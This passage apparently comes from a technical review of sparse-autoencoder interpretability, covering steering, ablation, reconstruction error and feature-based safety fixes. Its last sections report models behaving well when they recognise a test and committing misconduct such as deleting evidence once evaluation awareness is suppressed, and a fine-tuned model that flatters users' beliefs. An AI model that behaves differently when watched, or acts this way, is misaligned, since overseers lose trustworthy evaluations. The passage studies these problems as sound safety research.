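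Gradients estimate the effects of small edits, but steering edits are often large. Guo and colleagues compared features within 28 combinations of model and task. With a small steering step, the feature that gradients ranked highest had the strongest effect in all 28. It had the strongest effect in 16 when the step matched each feature's highest recorded activation, and in only 5 when the step was five times that size. Random choice would have picked the strongest feature in about 3. Anthropic held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its recorded maximum, so a gradient calculated on ordinary text might have predicted the effect poorly.

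Ablating a feature on an ordinary prompt removes only what the feature was contributing there. If the output changes, that is some evidence that the unedited model relies on the feature. Steering adds something that was not there, so by itself it is evidence only that the feature can be used to control the output.

### Tracing a particular answer

OpenAI uses a similar calculation to find out why a model gave a bad answer. Its researchers used to compare a faulty model with a sound one and look for features whose activity had changed. That requires two closely related models, and the features that changed most need not be the ones that cause the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, whose "provocative" feature could induce two separate faults, needed only the faulty model. For each feature i and each token of the prompt, they calculated

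δ_i = −(g · D_i) × ((h − h̄) · D_i)

Here g is the gradient of the loss, which is high when the model assigns the answer a low probability, and h̄ is the average activation over many prompts. A direction therefore scores high only if it both raises the answer's probability and is unusually prominent in the activation.

They scored each feature on a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt, subtracted one score from the other, and averaged the differences over many prompts. They used 35 pairs of answers for a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, and 148 for a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. For both models, the 100 features with the highest average scores included more that could steer the model towards or away from the fault than the 100 features whose activity had changed most. This agrees with Vetter and colleagues' finding that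 how much a feature's activity rose during fine-tuning did not predict how well it would steer.

Estimating a feature's effect from the gradient can miss causes where the gradient is close to zero. Suppose a model refuses a request when a danger score exceeds 1, and the score is currently 5. A small reduction changes nothing, so the gradient is close to zero, but reducing the score to 0 would end the refusal. Averaging the gradient over several points between the original and ablated values, as Marks and colleagues did for their circuits, reduces this problem.

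### How well features steer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of making Gemma 2 models write about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive, although one might expect features to be unusually good controls if they were the model's own variables. SAEs were also not competitive at detecting concepts in text. One of the simplest methods, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, was among the best at detection.

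*AxBench* uses another language model to score each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them gives 0 overall. A feature therefore scores badly if it has no effect, or if it has so much effect that the model stops answering the question.

Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar result from a benchmark for steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated from differences between average activations scored 84.5, and the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two directions came from different layers, so the gap may not be entirely due to the SAE.

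Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underrated SAEs because it relied on automatically generated labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and inactive in others, and used the tag as the label. They also chose a steering strength for each feature separately, whereas *AxBench* had used one setting for all of them. On several of the sites, the SAE features then scored about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, had scored in *AxBench*. The features still did worse than prompting.

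Some of this improvement comes from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels. The LoRA score came from the original concepts, so it isn't directly comparable with the new scores. But most of the gap between steering and prompting closed on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears, so the new labels were better descriptions of what the features do.

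Jørgensen and Hansen used a filter to keep only features with a measurable effect on the model's output, and were surprised that removing it made little difference. Features chosen entirely by the texts that activate them still mostly steered the model in line with their labels. This result is compatible with the proof that a feature's activity does not determine its effects. Strongly amplifying a feature that is active in posts about baseball may well produce text about baseball, but it is much harder to guess from the feature's activity whether it raises or lowers the probability of one particular answer.

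Steering scores are weak evidence for or against the use claim. Prompting works well because developers train models to follow instructions, so a feature could be one of the model's own variables and still control the output less well than a prompt. And any direction that reliably changes the topic of the output would score well, even if the model never moves its activations that way by itself. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

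### Whether readable features steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs of five types on three models. They measured readability by having a language model describe each feature and use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with the *AxBench* method.

SAEs with more readable features tended to be better at steering, but the relationship was weak. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.298. This means that in a random pair of the SAEs, the more readable one was also better at steering about 65 per cent of the time. The relationship was strongest among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and absent or slightly negative among those with 500 or more.

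The team then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering scores by about 52 per cent over the best existing selection method. Among SAEs judged only on these features, the relationship between readability and steering disappeared. We would expect it to weaken somewhat, because selecting strong features leaves less variation in steering to explain. The study also compares averages for whole SAEs, so readability and steering could still be more closely related at the level of individual features. Still, researchers who want a feature that steers well apparently gain little by looking for one that is easy to describe, so claims about what a feature controls need separate tests from claims about its label.

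### Testing a label by steering

Steering can test a label, but only if the experimenter tries cases where the label might be wrong. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiments with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. One feature, labelled as mentions of coffee, was active on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese. The unedited model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and the steered model with coffee. Steering in the opposite direction removed coffee from a sentence about a part of Swedish breakfasts that mostly comes from Brazil. These results support both the control claim and the label.

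A feature in a later layer had almost the same label, "references to coffee", but was also active on "coffin". The team steered against it and had the model complete a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The unedited model used the word "coffin", while the steered model used words such as "casket". Because the steered model avoided the word but could still refer to the object, the feature seems to detect the letters "coff" rather than any drink. An experimenter who tested it only on sentences about drinks would have confirmed the wrong label.

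Ronge and colleagues also found that a feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was active on exposure in photography. Steering against it affected text about photographs as well as text about chemical safety, so "exposure" would have been a better label.

A steering coefficient of 2 was enough for coffee, but the team used 10 for sadness and 15 for a feature that made the model write lists. Steering in early layers tended to make the model behave chaotically, while steering in late layers often had little effect. The team lacked the resources for a systematic survey and chose its examples by hand, so we can't infer how often labels fail. For safety purposes, the team considers a few easily found failures enough to justify caution. That seems right, because an engineer normally relies on a particular feature rather than the average one.

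### Ablation as a test of use

Ablation can show that a model needs a feature to produce some output. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the simplest features they could find, those that respond to a single word and its variants. They ablated these features in every layer of five models. Some models had more than one set of SAEs, which gave 208 layers to test. In 178 of them, ablating the feature lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than ablating other features of similar strength did.

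Cho and colleagues had chosen features whose decoder directions resembled the model's vector for the word. Part of this result could therefore come from subtracting a vector that points towards the word, as with Liu and Deng's "freezer" feature. To check this, they ran another comparison with features that resembled word vectors to the same degree. The single-word features still had significantly larger effects in eight of nine cases.

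Ablation in late layers mostly changed the output directly. In early layers, it had little direct effect on the output but caused much more disruption in the layers that followed.

The effect of an ablation also depended on the SAE. After each ablation, the team checked how highly the word still ranked in a prediction read straight from the edited layer. In Gemma 3 1B, the word stayed close to its earlier rank for 91 per cent of features from one family of SAEs, but only 68 per cent from another. The language model was the same, so how much it seemed to depend on a feature varied with how the SAE had divided up its activations. If one SAE spreads the information about a word over three features and another keeps it in one, ablating a single feature will do less damage with the first. An ablation therefore measures how much the model depends on the share of the information that one SAE assigns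 to a feature, which may be less than its dependence on the information as a whole.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated groups of features in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They gave Gemma 2 2B four tasks that it could do only by using the prompt: copying the word that had followed an earlier sequence, finding the label for a set of words, completing a rule about invented categories, and translating a word in the style of some examples. For each task, they selected the features that were active on at least 90 per cent of the examples and removed them all at the final token, keeping the reconstruction error. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of the same size whose features activated about as often and as strongly. The table gives the results for TopK SAEs on examples that the unedited model had answered correctly.

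| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them (%) | Average accuracy without matched random features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Finding a label | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| Completing a rule | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Translating | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

This is better evidence for the use claim than most steering results, because the team only removed contributions that the model had made itself. Removing nine of about 65,000 features eliminated most of the model's success on one task. The matched sets rule out the possibility that any nine equally active features would have had the same effect. However, the team tested each set as a whole, so individual features in it may be unnecessary. The result also depends on the SAE. With an older type, removing five features for copying reduced accuracy only to 95.7 per cent, compared with 98.3 per cent for the random sets.

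The label claim is less secure. A feature that is active on nearly every copying example might do the copying, or it might detect that the prompt consists of unrelated words, a signal that then triggers copying elsewhere in the model. Removing the feature would reduce accuracy in either case.

### Features whose effects change with the prompt

Hoang and colleagues also removed features one at a time, on up to 64 prompts each, and recorded how the score of every word in the vocabulary changed. If a feature always promoted the same words, these changes would all point in roughly the same direction. This happened in 3 of 239 cases for the features from the four tasks. For features connected with which country a city is in, it happened in 25 of the roughly 10,600 cases with enough data to judge, although in a larger share the changes varied in only a few directions.

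The features could still have a causal role even though their effects vary. A feature that helps to copy a word has to promote "apple" after one prompt and "car" after another, so its effect on the vocabulary should vary. The variation also doesn't show that the features are ambiguous in the way total cholesterol is, because the rest of the prompt is different each time, and most causes have different effects in different circumstances.

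This limits what we can predict from a label, because a list of the words a feature promotes would be accurate for very few of these features. It also suggests that adding a fixed amount of one direction is a poor way to control an operation such as copying, because the right change to the output depends on what the model is supposed to copy.

### Steering with a feature that is never active

A feature can control a concept that never activates it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrated this in a tiny artificial model whose concepts were known in advance. Under superposition, a model sometimes saves space by representing two concepts that rarely occur together as opposite directions on one line. Suppose "bridge" is (1, 0), "tax law" is (−1, 0), and an SAE has learned one feature for this line, with direction (1, 0). The feature can then control "tax law" even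 though "tax law" never activates it.

A text about tax law gives the activation (−3, 0). The encoder can't produce a negative value, so the feature's activation is zero, and ablating the feature changes nothing. But adding −3 times its direction to a neutral activation gives (−3, 0), the same activation as a text about tax law. Steering works because the model uses this direction for tax law, even though the feature's activation can't be used to detect tax law.

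Bal found five pairs like this, in which steering had a highly specific effect and ablation had none. They are a problem for the common practice of judging an SAE by whether its directions match known concepts. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features that passed such a test were never active when their concept was present. In a poorly trained one, 17 of 22 were never active, mostly because other features had crowded them out. Bal also tested GPT-2 with 83 concepts, but only seven had a matching feature. One of them failed in the same way, but the sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

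### Why an edit may not be selective

Eronen's complaint that psychological interventions usually change several things at once also applies to steering, because directions overlap. Gemma 2 9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.017. Jørgensen and Hansen tried steering strengths between 100 and 575 in this model. At a strength of 300, steering along one random direction typically shifts the activation by about 5 units along another.

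A shift of 5 units may be harmless, but directions for related concepts can overlap much more. If "coffee" and "breakfast" had a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 300 units of coffee would also add 90 units of breakfast. The experimenter might then credit coffee with an effect that comes partly from breakfast.

Steering also puts the model into states that no text produces. Suppose a feature's value, z, never exceeds 20 on ordinary text, and a later neuron computes max(0, z − 50), so it is always off in normal use. Setting the feature to 200, ten times its maximum, gives the neuron an output of 150. Any effect the neuron then has is a real result of the edit, but it plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Even a moderate setting can create an unusual state, because features that normally rise together no longer do. Ablation has this problem to a lesser degree, since most features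 are at zero most of the time, but it can still remove a feature while the features that usually occur with it stay active.

Ablation has a different weakness because later layers may compensate for the missing feature. Suppose a feature adds 2 to a word's score, and a later layer adds whatever brings the total to 3, which is normally 1. If an experimenter ablates the feature, the later layer adds 3 and the output doesn't change, although the feature normally supplies two thirds of the score.

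Strictly speaking, this edit is selective, because the later layer's response is an effect of the ablation. The experiment shows that the feature was not necessary, but someone might wrongly conclude that the model had not been using it. When the experimenter checks this by ablating the feature again with the later layer held at its value from the unedited run, the score falls by 2.

### What a successful steering result proves

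A successful steering experiment shows that moving activations along D_i changes the output in the observed way, for the amounts and prompts tested. Later layers must therefore respond to that direction or to something that overlaps with it. This control claim may be enough for someone who only wants a different output. The experiment does not show whether z_i measures what its label describes, whether smaller and more natural changes would have the same effect, or whether activations move this way when the model produces the behaviour without steering.

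Researchers can narrow these gaps with better controls. One control is an edit of the same size in a random direction, which shows whether the model would have reacted similarly to any disturbance. This test is fairly easy to pass, because later layers may ignore most random directions. Comparison with other features from the same dictionary is a harder test, particularly if those features are active as often and as strongly as the tested one. For example, Cho and colleagues matched features for resemblance to word vectors, which ruled out an alternative explanation that a random-direction control would not have ruled out.

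An experimenter can rule out effects that occur only in extreme states by keeping the feature within its natural range, for instance by setting it to its average or to its value on a similar text. If the behaviour changes only when the feature is set to many times its recorded maximum, the result supports the control claim and little else. The experimenter can also measure outputs that the edit should not affect. For example, amplifying a coffee feature should not reduce the model's accuracy at arithmetic.

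Swapping values between prompts combines several of these controls. Hoang and colleagues used one such test, RAVEL, to find their features for countries. An experimenter runs the model on a prompt about Paris and another about Tokyo, then copies selected feature values from the Tokyo run into the Paris run. If those features encode the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer correctly about other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris. The model itself produced every value in the edit, and the unchanged answers show that the edit did not simply make the model treat Paris as Tokyo.

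The smallest set of features found that could do this for many cities contained between 2,828 and 12,900 of the 65,000 in the dictionary, depending on the type of SAE. Many were active on only a few of the prompts, as expected for features that represent particular places. The model may well use a variable for the country a city is in, but no single feature corresponds to it.

Even a swap can succeed through a mechanism the model does not normally use. In the three-number toy model that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, copying input A's position along one direction into input B gives B the same output as A, although their outputs differed only because of h_3. Copying h_3 alone from A raises B's output from 0 to 1, while copying h_1 or h_2 alone leaves it at 0.

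In a real model, nobody knows in advance how to divide a direction into parts like these. A successful swap still supports the use claim only if the part of the direction that differs between the two prompts is also the part that affects the output.

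## What the reconstruction error leaves out

Steering and ablation act on features, so neither can test the reconstruction error, the part of an activation that the features fail to rebuild. Later layers still receive this error. A dictionary could leave it out and still include every variable the model uses if the error were random noise, but if the model relies on it, the dictionary omits some causes of the model's behaviour.

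### Three measures of what is missing

Researchers use the word "error" for several quantities. Unexplained variance is the average squared length of the error divided by the total variance of the activations. For the Sonnet SAEs it was at most 35 per cent. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied public SAEs for several open models. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give their fitted curve as

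unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 m^(−0.317)

where m is the number of features. This works out at about 31 per cent for 16,000 features and 22 per cent for a million. The curve levels off near 19 per cent, but that floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured, and it doesn't prove that some of the error is impossible to remove.

To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers run the model with the reconstruction b + Dz in place of h and see how much its prediction loss rises. They often express the result as "loss recovered", which depends on a baseline. In an invented example, a model's loss is normally 3.0 and rises to 3.2 with the reconstruction. If replacing the activation with zeros raises the loss to 11, the SAE recovers 7.8 of the 8 units of added loss, or 97.5 per cent. If replacing it with its average raises the loss only to 5, the same SAE recovers 90 per cent.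 Researchers use both baselines. A stricter test replaces many layers at once, which lets errors build up. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of a model's MLPs with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts.

The third measure, the replacement score, comes from attribution graphs. It is the share of the influence on an output that researchers can trace back to the input tokens through features alone. The rest starts at error nodes. According to Shi and colleagues, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features scored 0.61 on an 18-layer model, so 39 per cent of the influence started at error nodes. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total size, scored 0.37.

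Most of that gap comes from the length of the paths. About 80 per cent of the influence on a typical node came from something other than error nodes when using the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 78 per cent when using the separate ones. But the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. If every step carries the same risk of ending at an error node, we would expect scores of about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the real ones. Shorter paths aren't always better, though. The LessWrong post *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy model in which a cross-layer transcoder rewrites a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations, which would raise the score but make the graph a worse account of what the model does.

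Even scores with the same name can differ. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains that the replacement score on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, counts only the features that a user has put into groups. The score therefore depends on how much of the graph the user kept.

These figures can't be converted into one another. The cross-layer transcoder that left 39 per cent of the influence to error nodes had a reconstruction error of only about 11.5 per cent. The measures can also rank methods in opposite orders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders for Gemma 3 4B with the model's own most active neurons. The transcoders left less variance unexplained, but the neurons, after a linear correction, gave predictions closer to the original model's. On the replacement score, the neurons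 did worse than one family of transcoders but better than another. Training the linear correction directly for accurate predictions favours the neurons on that measure. But when they added further corrections, unexplained variance fell and predictions didn't improve, so at least some of the variance that transcoders capture evidently doesn't affect the output.

### How a small error can carry half the effect

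Suppose an activation has a variance of 1, made up of a rebuilt part r with a variance of 0.95 and an unrelated error e with a variance of 0.05. A later layer computes r + 4e, so it reads the error four times as strongly as the rest. The typical size of each contribution is its standard deviation:

- from the rebuilt part: √0.95 ≈ 0.97
- from the error: 4 × √0.05 ≈ 0.89

The SAE explains 95 per cent of the variance, but nearly half the effect runs through the reconstruction error e. If e had no effect on the later layer, the same SAE would capture everything in the activation that affected that layer. SAE training does not distinguish between the two cases, because its objective does not measure effects on later layers.

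A small share of the variance in a model's activations can have a large effect on its output, according to a 2026 report by Gurnee and others that Shi and colleagues describe. The researchers took activations representing a concept and isolated the part that lies along a few directions with a strong influence on the model's choice of words. That part held a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When they exchanged it for the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they exchanged everything else. The experiment used a proprietary model, and nobody seems to have replicated it. It also doesn't show that an SAE would miss the influential part.

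An SAE can also devote many features to a direction that has little effect on the model's output. Braun and colleagues studied the direction with the most variance at one point in a model. A standard SAE had devoted 593 features to it, but changing the activation along it had no real effect on the output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two features for the same direction.

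### What the error contains

The error is a function of h, so a complicated enough formula could always predict it. Engels and colleagues measured how well a linear formula predicts it. A linear formula should do well if the dictionary lacks a direction altogether. For example, if nothing in the dictionary covers the third coordinate of h, the error in that coordinate is h_3. It should do worse on mistakes the encoder makes only on some inputs, such as ignoring a concept when it is weakly present.

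The reconstruction error has structure that random noise would lack. Averaged over coordinates, the linear formula accounted for between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A similar formula for the error's squared length accounted for 70 to 95 per cent. Larger and smaller SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens.

In the middle layers, larger dictionaries reduced the predictable part of the error but barely changed the remainder. Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part includes features a larger dictionary would learn, while the SAE itself may introduce much of the remainder. As evidence, they report that when they trained new SAEs on each part, the one trained on the remainder left more variance unexplained (59 per cent against 54) and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. But both parts affected the model's predictions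 roughly in proportion to their size, so researchers can't ignore the remainder.

### Rare features, dense structure or poor training

The most hopeful explanation is that SAEs miss rare concepts and would find them with more features and more data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* supports this with a test on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. The best type of SAE recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other types recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

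More features would help less if the error comes from information the model needs on nearly every token, because a sparse dictionary is penalised each time it represents that information. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined features that are active very often, which some researchers had dismissed as training accidents. Many had recognisable functions, such as tracking a token's position or its part of speech. When the team removed the space these features occupy and retrained the SAE, it learned few new dense features, so the density seems to come from the language model. If dense information is also spread over many directions, even a perfect dictionary will lose most of it, as Ma and colleagues' theorem showed for the varying part of a reasoning passage.

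Curved structure, such as the circle that represents the time of day, is harder to judge. Covering a curve more finely takes more features, but Shi and colleagues point out that this alone doesn't imply an error that no dictionary could remove.

Finally, some of the error may come from training. The older sparsity penalty pushes every feature value towards zero, so the SAE underestimates the strength of even the concepts it has found. Some features never activate, so they contribute nothing. The encoder may also pick a poor combination of entries from a good dictionary. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best entries. Unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 per cent, and the part that a linear formula couldn't predict barely changed. In those SAEs, at least, the encoder's choices caused little of the error.

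All of these explanations may apply to the same SAE. However, reducing the error does not reliably produce the right dictionary. In one test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that a wrong dictionary can have a lower error than the correct one if the SAE allows too few features to be active at once.

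A dictionary that mixes concepts can have a lower reconstruction error than the correct one. Suppose "bridge" is (1, 0), "river" is (0, 1), and only one feature can be active per text. The correct dictionary has one feature for each concept, so on a text about both, (1, 1), it can rebuild only one of them and leaves a squared error of 1. A single mixed feature, (1, 1)/√2, leaves no error on that text. On a text about just one concept, the correct dictionary leaves no error and the mixed feature leaves 0.5. If 60 per cent of the texts mention both concepts and the rest mention one, the average error is 0.6 for the correct dictionary and 0.2 for the mixed feature.

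A dictionary can even have gaps that no measure of reconstruction error would reveal. Shi and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" had absorbed the information about the word's first letter, and ablating that feature damaged the model's ability to spell the word. Training for sparsity encourages this arrangement.

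### Leftover correlations

Psychologists treat patterns in a model's residuals as a warning that the model may be missing something. Suppose depression has loadings of 0.5 for insomnia and 0.6 for fatigue. A common cause model then predicts a correlation of 0.3 between the two symptoms. If the real correlation is 0.5, something other than depression has to explain the remaining 0.2. Another hidden factor might affect both symptoms, or insomnia might cause fatigue directly.

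The same reasoning applies to SAEs, except that the numbers in a single activation can't affect one another. Structure in the error must therefore come from something the dictionary lacks or from the way the SAE uses the features it has. If an SAE had a complete dictionary but underestimated every feature by a tenth, its error would still be perfectly predictable. Engels and colleagues checked for this shrinkage and found that the reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short. But the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, whereas shrinkage alone would give nearly 1. So the structured error counts against the claim that these dictionaries are complete.

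A realist can accept this and reply that an incomplete list can still contain real items. Chemists had correctly listed oxygen and nitrogen among the gases in air before they knew about argon, which makes up about 1 per cent of the atmosphere. In the 1890s, Lord Rayleigh noticed that nitrogen taken from air was slightly denser than nitrogen from chemical compounds, and this discrepancy led to argon's discovery.

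A dictionary may contain some features that correspond to variables the model computes and others that owe more to the dictionary's training. Shabalin and Piotrowski's work offers some evidence for this. They looked for transcoder features that closely match a single neuron in both what activates them and what they add to the output. In one set of transcoders with about 32,000 features, around 8,100 matched a neuron. About 94 per cent of those reappeared in a transcoder trained with another seed, compared with about 9 per cent of the other features. The features that matched neurons also reproduced the MLP's response to small changes in its input much better than the others did.

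The reply has a limit, because omissions can distort the entries that remain. A dictionary with too few entries may merge concepts that often occur together, as with the bridge and the river. Leaving a factor out of a factor model can similarly inflate the loadings on the remaining factors, and the chemists' measured density for nitrogen was slightly wrong until they knew about argon. The realist therefore needs evidence for each feature, and can't infer that a particular entry is real from the quality of the whole dictionary.

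### Ablation with and without the error

Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error during an ablation can change the result. Suppose the model answers correctly only when a score exceeds 2.5. On one prompt, the features contribute 3 to this score, including 1 from the feature under test, and the error contributes 2, for a total of 5. If the experimenter ablates the feature and keeps the error, the score is 4 and the answer is still correct. Dropping the error as well lowers the score to 2, and the answer is wrong.

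Comparing this with a run that drops only the error doesn't solve the problem. The score in that run is 3, so the answer stays correct until the feature is also removed. The feature is essential only to a model that has already lost the error, but the comparison makes it look essential to the original model. An experimenter can check whether dropping the error has damaged the model by running the whole procedure without changing any feature, which Lamsiyah and colleagues call a "null edit".

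*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, measured how much the error can matter in a real circuit. The team returned to the task of choosing a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". In all but the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B, they replaced the errors in the residual stream at the last token with their averages. Faithfulness, which is 1 for the intact model, fell to 0.13. They then reset about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values, and faithfulness recovered to between 0.75 and 0.85.

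The errors had therefore affected the verb largely through later features, so dropping them would disturb those features before the experimenter ablated anything. It is less clear what the errors contained. The team favours the explanation that the model builds up the subject's number over several layers, and SAEs trained on one layer at a time detect it only once it is complete. The errors might also hold ordinary features that the SAEs missed. A reader suggested that reconstructions without the errors are so unlike normal activations that later layers stop working properly. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Copying the errors from a prompt with a different subject made the other form of the verb more likely, so the errors must carry some information about the particular sentence.

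### A small error and unreliable control

In August 2026, Kendiukhov tested whether a very accurate dictionary gives good control over a model in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*. The model, AION-1, estimates the properties of galaxies from images and catalogue data. It also receives a map of where other software has detected objects. Shifting this map by 25 pixels reduced the typical estimate of a galaxy's brightness by 79 per cent, even though the image was the same.

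Kendiukhov trained an SAE with 8,192 features, 32 of them active at a time, on one layer of AION-1. The SAE left only 3.2 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 24.2 per cent for principal component analysis with 32 components. Some features were far more active with the correct map than with the shifted one, so they seemed to be the variable the model uses to represent that an object is present. Kendiukhov combined the most selective of these features into a steering direction, added it to the model's activations for galaxies with shifted maps, and measured recovery, the share of the lost brightness estimate that steering restored.

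This SAE recovered 31.5 per cent. Subtracting the average activation with the shifted map from the average with the correct map gave a direction that recovered 64.3 per cent at the same length. A random direction recovered 13.4 per cent. Kendiukhov repeated the test with 14 more SAEs, and the table shows five of the 15.

| Features | Active at once | Seed | Variance unexplained (%) | Recovery (%) |
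|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 32 | 1 | 4.9 | 63.9 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 2 | 4.9 | 45.5 |
| 8,192 | 32 | 0 | 3.2 | 31.5 |
| 8,192 | 64 | 0 | 2.3 | 53.5 |
| 32,768 | 16 | 0 | 6.7 | 74.7 |

Recovery ranged from 26 to 74.7 per cent across the 15 SAEs, and only two beat the simple subtraction. Changing only the seed moved recovery by up to 18 points. The SAE with the best recovery had the largest reconstruction error, and nearly nine in ten of its features were never active. Across all 15, the correlation between unexplained variance and recovery was about 0.33, so the less accurate SAEs steered slightly better, if anything, but with so few cases this could easily be chance.

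All 15 did beat the random direction, so the features carried some information about the map. Kendiukhov chose them by how much their activity changed, which Guo and colleagues showed to be a poor guide to the effect of an edit. Features chosen another way might have steered better. The study covers one layer of a model that doesn't process language.

It also does not show that the missing 3.2 per cent contains the real variable. For that part to contribute as much as the other 96.8 per cent, later layers would have to weight it about 5.5 times as strongly, since √(0.968/0.032) ≈ 5.5. A direct test would be to copy only the reconstruction error from a run with the correct map into a run with the shifted one, and measure how much of the brightness estimate returns.

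## What follows for safety fixes that steer or remove features

Developers have begun to consider steering for products as well as for research. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that, in a narrow set of cases, it would steer Claude Fable 5 without telling the user, to stop the model from helping people develop frontier AI models. After strong criticism, Anthropic changed the safeguard within two days and began passing such requests openly to a different model. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a safety report published with the models, refers to the earlier version of the safeguard.

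A developer who relies on steering or ablation expects an edit that worked in tests to work on untested requests too. Whether this expectation is reasonable depends on whether the feature is a common cause of the behaviour, one part of a network, or a composite.

### What each reading predicts for a fix

If a feature is the common cause of sabotage, lying and flattery, lowering its value should reduce all three in proportion to their loadings on it. Removing the feature should end all the misconduct it produces, including kinds that nobody tested. If further training restores the feature, all three behaviours should return together.

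In a network, a behaviour can continue by another route after an engineer removes one of its causes. Suppose a harmful request sets part B of a model to 1, part C takes the value 2 − B, and the model complies if B + C is at least 1. Without any edit, both parts are 1 and the model complies. If an engineer removes B by setting it to 0, C rises to 2 and the model still complies. It also complies if the engineer removes only C, because B is still 1. The behaviour stops only if the engineer removes both. It therefore helps to record how other parts of the model change after an edit, much as Blanken and colleagues followed the order in which symptoms changed during therapy.

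The effect of changing a composite feature depends on how the engineer changes it. Take again a feature whose value is the sum of two neurons' activations, n_1 + n_2, and suppose that misconduct depends only on n_1. Steering that lowers both activations reduces misconduct. But if a developer trains the model to keep the feature's value low, training may lower only n_2. The misconduct would then continue, even though the feature's low value would suggest that it had stopped. Anthropic avoided this risk with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a limited set of partners in April 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic used features to find problems in training but never used their activations as a direct training signal.

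### Suppressing evaluation awareness

A model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises the scenario as a test. Anthropic calls this recognition evaluation awareness. If it explains the good behaviour, the test reveals little about what the model will do in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an attempt to suppress this awareness and see how the model then behaves.

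The team chose 14 directions that might represent the idea of a test. Ten belonged to SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, one was the activation for a sentence announcing a fictional scenario minus the activation for a sentence announcing a real one. The team then steered Sonnet 4.5 against one direction at a time, at every token.

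The main test had 100 scenarios that gave the model an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting evidence before a compliance check. The table compares it with two other tests. The steered figures are for whichever direction produced the most misconduct.

| Test | Responses mentioning a test, unsteered (%) | Misconduct, unsteered (%) | Misconduct, steered (%) | Misconduct by the older Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
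|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | over 80 | 0 | 8–9 | about 11 |
| Research sabotage | 100 | 0 | a few | over 40 |
| Financial crimes | 10 | 0 | 0 | not given |

In the main test, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but most raised misconduct to 5 per cent or less, and some did not raise it at all. As a control, the team steered against ten random SAE features at the same strength, which produced no misconduct and a smaller fall in mentions, so the results were not just an effect of strong steering. The evidence from the sabotage test is weaker because it had only 50 scenarios, so "a few per cent" could mean a single case.

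The directions that captured "this is a test" differed in how much they changed misconduct relative to mentions of testing. If one variable both prompted the mentions and held back misconduct, that ratio should have been roughly constant. Anthropic suspects that evaluation awareness has many dimensions, only some of which affect conduct.

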